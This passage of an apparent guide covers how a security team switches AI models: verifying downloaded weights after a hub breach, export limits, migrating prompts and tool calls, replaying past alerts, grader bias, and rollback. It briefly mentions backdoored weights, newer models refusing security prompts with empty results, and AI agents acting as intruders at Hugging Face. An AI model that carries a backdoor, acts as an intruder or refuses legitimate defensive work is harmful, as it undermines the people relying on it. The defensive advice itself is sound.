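An outside host is a reasonable compromise for material that an organisation may send off-site under contract. The contract should state which country the machines are in, who can read and store the requests, and exactly which weights and quantisation the host will run. Unless the contract specifies the weights and quantisation, the host could save memory by switching to a more heavily quantised version, and the customer might notice only that the answers had got worse.

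Running the model in-house also adds work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, security testing and enforcing usage rules, much of which a closed provider would otherwise do. A small team should budget for these hours as well as the server.

### Can the team trust the files?

A breach at a model hub can create a sudden need for an open-weight model while casting doubt on the usual source of such models. For example, Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at its own platform, which distributes that model.

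The hash on the breached hub's own page is little help, so the user needs one that the intruder could not have changed:

1. The best one is the organisation's own record, made when it approved the model before the breach.
2. The developer may have published hashes on its own website or signed the model with a key that was never on the hub.
3. Another hub may have a separate copy. GLM-5.2 is on both Hugging Face and ModelScope.
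4. A trusted organisation may have downloaded the model before the breach and can send the hashes of its copy. They take up little space, so someone can even read them out over the phone.

For the July intrusion, a copy of GLM-5.2 would be usable only if it was downloaded before 9 July, when the recorded activity began. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) dates the model's release to mid-June, so people had about three weeks to download it safely.

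A second hub is useful only if its copy is independent. If it copied the files from the first hub after the break-in, it may have the attacker's version. Upload dates can help rule this out, and so can asking the developer. Two hubs may also split the same weights into different files, in which case the file hashes will differ. The team can then hash each tensor separately. It also has to compare the configuration, the chat template and any code.

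All this is slow in an emergency. Downloading 753 GB takes about an hour and 40 minutes at one gigabit per second, and nearly 17 hours at a tenth of that speed. The team then has to hash the files on a clean machine outside the compromised network. Downloading the model in advance and storing the hashes separately from the copy avoids both the delay and the circular problem.

Matching hashes prove that the files are the developer's, but the developer could still have trained a backdoor into the weights. A model also keeps its biases when a team runs it on its own machines. CAISI ran DeepSeek V3.1 locally in 2025 and found that it agreed with misleading Chinese government talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for US models. This hardly matters when a model extracts times and addresses from a log, but it could matter if the team asks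 which country was behind an attack.

### Will it remain available?

An organisation can keep running weights it has already downloaded, but new ones may become harder to get. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export limits in late 2026. Ding and Anderson, in Business Standard, describe a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that count as "world-leading" could also face restrictions on their use abroad. The proposal's reach would depend largely on how officials define "world-leading".

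Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, although Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight families. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from the three companies are weaker at offence but better at defence. If so, a security team that needs a model to read logs may lose little by using one of them. The team should still test the new models on malware analysis, because removing offensive material from the training data could also remove material that defenders need.

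If the supply of new weights stopped, a stored model would keep working but fall further behind the best closed models. A model that was four to seven months behind at its release would be 16 to 19 months behind a year later, assuming the closed models kept improving at the same pace. That lag may be acceptable for sorting log entries, but it is a bigger problem for analysing new malware, because attackers can use the newer models.

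The licence also affects how long an organisation can rely on a model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash have the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The full GLM-5.3 has a licence that requires very large companies to get permission for one use. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes this licence as practically equivalent to MIT for everyone else. Organisations that work for governments should also check whether their contracts allow Chinese models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one American open-weight alternative, though it dates from 2025.

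An organisation that can maintain two replacement models should choose ones that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A second closed model is usually the quickest substitute during an outage because the organisation doesn't need its own hardware to run it, and it may be stronger than any model available to download. A stored open-weight model is more useful when a provider refuses to process the evidence or a government cuts off access. A software company that can maintain only one replacement will probably be better off with the closed model, but a security team that handles confidential attack data has more reason to keep the open-weight one.

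## Move the work to the new model and test it

A model that passed its vetting still has to work inside the organisation's own software, with prompts and tools that people built around another model. The cut-over, when live work moves from the old model to the new one, is safest in six steps:

1. List every place where the organisation's software calls the old model.
2. Move the model's name, settings and prompts out of the program code and into separate files.
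3. Adapt the messages and tool calls to the new model's format.
4. Give the new model past cases with known answers.
5. Run both models on live work, but act only on the old model's answers.
6. Give the new model a small share of the live work, then the rest.

### Find every call to the old model

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the provider had shut the model down. GitHub contains many hobby projects, so companies may switch sooner, but popular projects were as late as obscure ones.

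In 94% of cases, programmers had to edit the source code because it contained the model's name. About a quarter had to change three or more files. A text search can miss calls from scheduled jobs or other vendors' software, so the team should also check the bills and each API key's usage records. If a key for the old model still shows traffic after the last planned change, the team missed something that still calls that model.

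In about 8% of the cases that reviewers confirmed, the software hid the failure by turning the provider's error into what looked like an ordinary result. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. An alert system that treated an error as "harmless" would be far more dangerous. The team can check for this by blocking the old model on a test system and confirming that every program raises an alarm.

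If prompts and model names are kept in files separate from the code, a team can switch models, and switch back, without editing the program. Each model should have its own copy of the prompts, so that changes for the new model leave the old set intact. Some teams also send all calls through a gateway. Kim concludes that this makes the eventual change smaller, but the median number of added lines was 20 in projects that already had a gateway and 8 in those without one. Perhaps the projects with gateways were larger. They were also no more likely to switch on time.

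### Adapt tool calls and the harness

A tool call is a structured request from the model for the surrounding software to do something, such as search a log. Providers use different formats, and libraries such as *ToolRegistry* (2025) convert between the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini formats. But a model may not follow the expected format. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5-Coder models wrote their tool calls as ordinary text, in a part of the reply that the software did not check for them.

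Such a mismatch can occur without any error message. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model 200 tasks that required a tool. With the settings documented for the model's family, the server recognised none of the model's tool calls, although 166 replies contained one in a usable form. Changing only the chat template or only the parser (the program that finds tool calls in the reply) did not help, but changing both raised the number of recognised calls to 196. Before testing a model's judgement, the team should therefore give it a task that it can complete only with a tool, and check that the tool ran.

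The rest of the harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) also affects how well the model performs. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models in several harnesses on 63 difficult command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

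How a harness handles mistakes is part of the explanation. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi K3 completed one of these tasks in two other harnesses.

The model developer's own harness is not always the best choice. *EvoX* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code worked best with Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, but in the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT never got its highest score in Codex. The team should test the new model in the harness it will use, and try a second harness before rejecting a model that does badly.

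A new model may also accept less text at once. If each call could hold only a quarter as much, a log like Hugging Face's would need about four times as many calls, and more of the intruder's sequences of actions would be split between two calls. Limits on answer length are easier to overlook. OpenHands limited answers to about 16,000 tokens for models reached through a custom address, until Li and colleagues raised the limit. A report cut off at such a limit may be unreadable to the next program or may lack its last findings.

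### Keep the old prompts until a test fails

Researchers disagree about how badly prompts transfer between models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call the problem "both common and severe", while offering a tool to solve it. Other results are milder:

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration* | A business search product moved from GPT-4-32k to newer GPT models with its old prompts | Tests passed fell from 100% to 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview |
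| *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) | Models received prompts optimised for other models | Accuracy changed by −1.4% on average |
| *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) | The same, on chess puzzles | 31 of 49 transfers helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference |
| Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* | A customer-service product moved from Claude 3 Haiku to other models | Adapted prompts were not clearly better than the old one |

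The studies partly measure different things. Wang and colleagues compare a borrowed prompt with one optimised for the new model, while *Surrogate Fidelity* compares a borrowed prompt with the new model's ordinary performance. A borrowed prompt can therefore leave performance no worse than usual and still do less well than an optimised one.

In the search product, GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. When a user asked about a trend "over time", it sometimes left out the sorting by date that the older model had inferred. More explicit prompts brought the pass rate back to 100%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the company revises its prompts until the tests pass. The company also built a separate set of 110 questions for future migrations.

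Rewriting prompts can make answers worse. In the customer-service product, Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser lowered the estimated share of correct answers by 3.3 points on one of two test sets. Adding a few examples of correctly formatted answers helped more and quickly fixed one Qwen model's formatting errors. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* also found that plain instructions transfer reliably, while output formats need adapting. It therefore makes sense to fix the format first and rewrite only the prompts that fail a test.

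### Replay past cases

Past cases are most useful when people later established what happened. Each one should include the full input and the old model's answer. The team has to save these answers while the old model is still running, because a provider may withdraw it without notice.

An average score can hide serious losses. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three successive GPT models on 900 questions, asking each question 50 times. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. The researchers chose tests that were neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so routine work may show fewer changes.

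After the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same test fell 3.9 points under strict marking but only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small differences in format. A person might hardly notice those differences, but they could break a program that expects an exact format. The team should mark answers as strictly as the next step in its process requires.

Single runs are also unreliable. Xu and Wu compared one randomly chosen answer from each model and saw a change from right to wrong in only 87 of 202 reliable regressions, so important cases need several runs each.

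In security work, the alert threshold is worth checking separately. If a model rates alerts from 0 to 100 and the system pages someone at 80, the new model may rate three times as many alerts at 80 or higher, or hardly any. The team can choose a new threshold using half of the past cases and test it on the other half.

The new model may also refuse prompts that the old one answered. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that three newer Claude models returned an empty result for a prompt because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 had produced an answer. A program could easily treat an empty result as "nothing found". The output format therefore needs separate values for "no threat" and "not processed", and a person or another model has to handle every item marked "not processed".

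### Check who is grading

Many teams use a language model to grade long answers, such as incident summaries. If that grader is the old model, or a close relative, it may favour the old model's answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight models ranked their own medical answers higher than outside graders did, with or without a marking guide. Hiding the models' names doesn't fix this, since the bias was slightly weaker when the graders knew them. However, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong preference of this kind when leading models graded answers about child safety.

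A grader can also be inaccurate without being biased. Casey and colleagues marked 146 answers by hand to test their automatic graders. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted an estimated 91% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. A grader from a standard toolkit accepted 76% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers accounted for these error rates when comparing the models, which made the results less precise but reflected their uncertainty more accurately.

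A team should do the same, using a grader from a third developer and giving it the correct answers. People should grade every case where a mistake would be serious.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a security team replays 200 past alerts and has each model decide whether each alert is a real attack. The team will accept a loss of accuracy only if it is under 5 percentage points. The numbers here are invented.

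| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 170 | 14 | 184 |
| Old model wrong | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The old model is right on 92% of the alerts and the new one on 88%, a loss of 4 points. Because both models saw the same alerts, only the 20 disagreements affect the difference. Let *b* be the 14 alerts that only the old model got right, *c* the 6 that only the new model got right, and *n* the total of 200:

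- loss = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 8 / 200 = 0.04
- standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √19.68 / 200 ≈ 0.0222
- 95% interval = 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0222, or a loss of about −0.35 to 8.35 points

The new model could be very slightly better than the old one or more than 8 points worse, so the test has not shown that the loss stays under 5 points. Wang and Sang use a related method, the exact McNemar test, which calculates how often two equally good models would split their disagreements at least this unevenly. For a split of 14 to 6, that is about 12% of the time. This result does not prove that the models are equally good, because 200 alerts are too few to tell.

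If the models kept disagreeing at the same rates, more cases would narrow the interval:

| Past alerts | Only old right | Only new right | 95% interval for the loss | Under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 6 | −0.35 to 8.35 | Not shown |
| 800 | 56 | 24 | 1.8 to 6.2 | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 280 | 120 | 3.03 to 4.97 | Yes, barely |

The team needs so many alerts because the measured loss is close to the limit. If the loss were only 2 points, with the same rate of disagreement, about 430 alerts would be enough.

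To measure the loss on 4,000 alerts, people would have to check only the 400 or so on which the models disagree. When both models give the same yes-or-no verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference in how many they get right stays the same. People should still check some of the agreements, because attacks that both models miss appear only there.

Even a precise average may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that 13 of the new model's 14 extra mistakes were false alarms and one was a missed intrusion, while all six of the old model's were false alarms. At $50 per false alarm, the new model's seven additional false alarms cost $350. If the missed intrusion costs $500,000, it costs over 1,400 times as much as those seven combined, although it lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

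The team therefore needs a separate test with real attacks. If the 200 alerts contained ten attacks and the new model caught all of them, it could still miss up to 26% of similar attacks, at 95% confidence. To get that figure below 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Few organisations have had that many intrusions, but the team can add recordings from security exercises.

### Run both models, then move the work

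In the parallel run, the new model receives live cases, but its answers go only into a log. Its tools must be read-only, or both models might try to block the same account. The run also sends live data to a second provider, so the contract with that provider has to be in place first. A run of a week or two usually includes both busy and quiet periods.

The team can then give the new model perhaps 5% of the work. The team should assign whole incidents instead of single alerts, so that one model gets all the related evidence. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes a similar limited rollout at Alibaba for changes to the software that runs its models. Engineers compare the new version's error rates, abnormal outputs, speed and resource use with those of the version already in service.

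Sending a small share of alerts to the new model reveals crashes and slow answers, but not modest losses of quality. With 400 alerts a day, a 5% share is 20 alerts, and a model that is 4 percentage points less accurate would make less than one extra mistake a day. If the first few days go well, the share can rise to 25% and then to 100%.

In an emergency, the team does not have time for all of these steps. Which ones it can shorten depends on how much harm an unnoticed error could do.

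| Step | What to do in an emergency |
|---|---|
| List the calls | Cover only the urgent task |
| Rewrite prompts | Skip, except to fix the format |
| Check formats and tool calls | Never skip; this takes minutes |
| Replay past cases | Cut to an hour, but include the known attacks |
| Run both models | Skip if the old one is gone or unsafe; have a person check a sample of live answers |
| Move the work gradually | Skip if necessary, but require approval for every action that changes something |
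| Prepare a way to stop | Never skip |

The team must still confirm that the new provider is allowed to receive the data, because a leak, unlike a badly worded prompt, cannot be fixed later.

### Roll back, or return to the old tool

The team should agree on the conditions for rollback before the cut-over, because people who have just finished a difficult switch will be tempted to give the new model another day. One person on each shift needs the authority to roll back without asking anyone. For the security team in the example, any of these would be sufficient reason:

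- the new model dismisses a confirmed intrusion;
- over 1% of its answers in an hour are empty, unreadable or refused;
- it tries to use a tool in a way that the team has forbidden;
- urgent alerts wait longer than 15 minutes.

Rolling back to the old model makes sense only if that model is still available and safe. Otherwise the work goes to a second fallback or to people. The team then has to review the new model's decisions, especially the alerts it closed. This requires a record of which model made each decision, which *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping for industrial machinery.

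Returning to a repaired or restored tool after weeks away is a new cut-over. It should happen only when:

1. the vendor has explained the failure and fixed its cause;
2. the team has installed a clean version and replaced the old keys;
3. the tool passes the current replay tests, since the vendor may have changed its filters or the model itself;
4. the expected benefit is worth another switch.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests whenever the model, its version or the prompts change, then accepting the change or rolling it back. The same tests can be used when switching back. If the replacement works well, the fourth condition may never be met, and the old tool can become the fallback.

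### Rehearse the switch

A fallback that once worked may fail later because a key has expired, someone has changed a prompt or the provider has tightened its filters. Past experience of switching models doesn't replace practice. Kim found that the 85 projects that had gone through at least two model retirements were as likely to be late for the later ones as for the first, though they made their repairs sooner.

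A plan for the team in the example could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of security monitoring, with a named deputy; both can switch models without further approval |
| Frequency | Every three months, and after any change to the fallback, prompts or harness; once a year without warning |
| Time limit | Four hours from the announcement until the fallback handles live alerts |
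| Pass mark | Every test answer and tool call readable; all 60 recorded attacks detected; false alarms few enough for the staff on duty to check; rollback finished within 15 minutes |

The rehearsal should begin with someone blocking the old model to simulate a sudden withdrawal. The team then runs the emergency procedure on a copy of the system and supervises the fallback model while it handles real alerts for an hour. Four hours is a reasonable limit for this work because an intruder can do a lot in a day, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

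The owner should replace some of the recorded attacks before each rehearsal, or the team will gradually tune its prompts to the test. If the fallback fails, the owner has two weeks to fix the problem and repeat the rehearsal. Until the fallback passes, the organisation should plan as if it had none.
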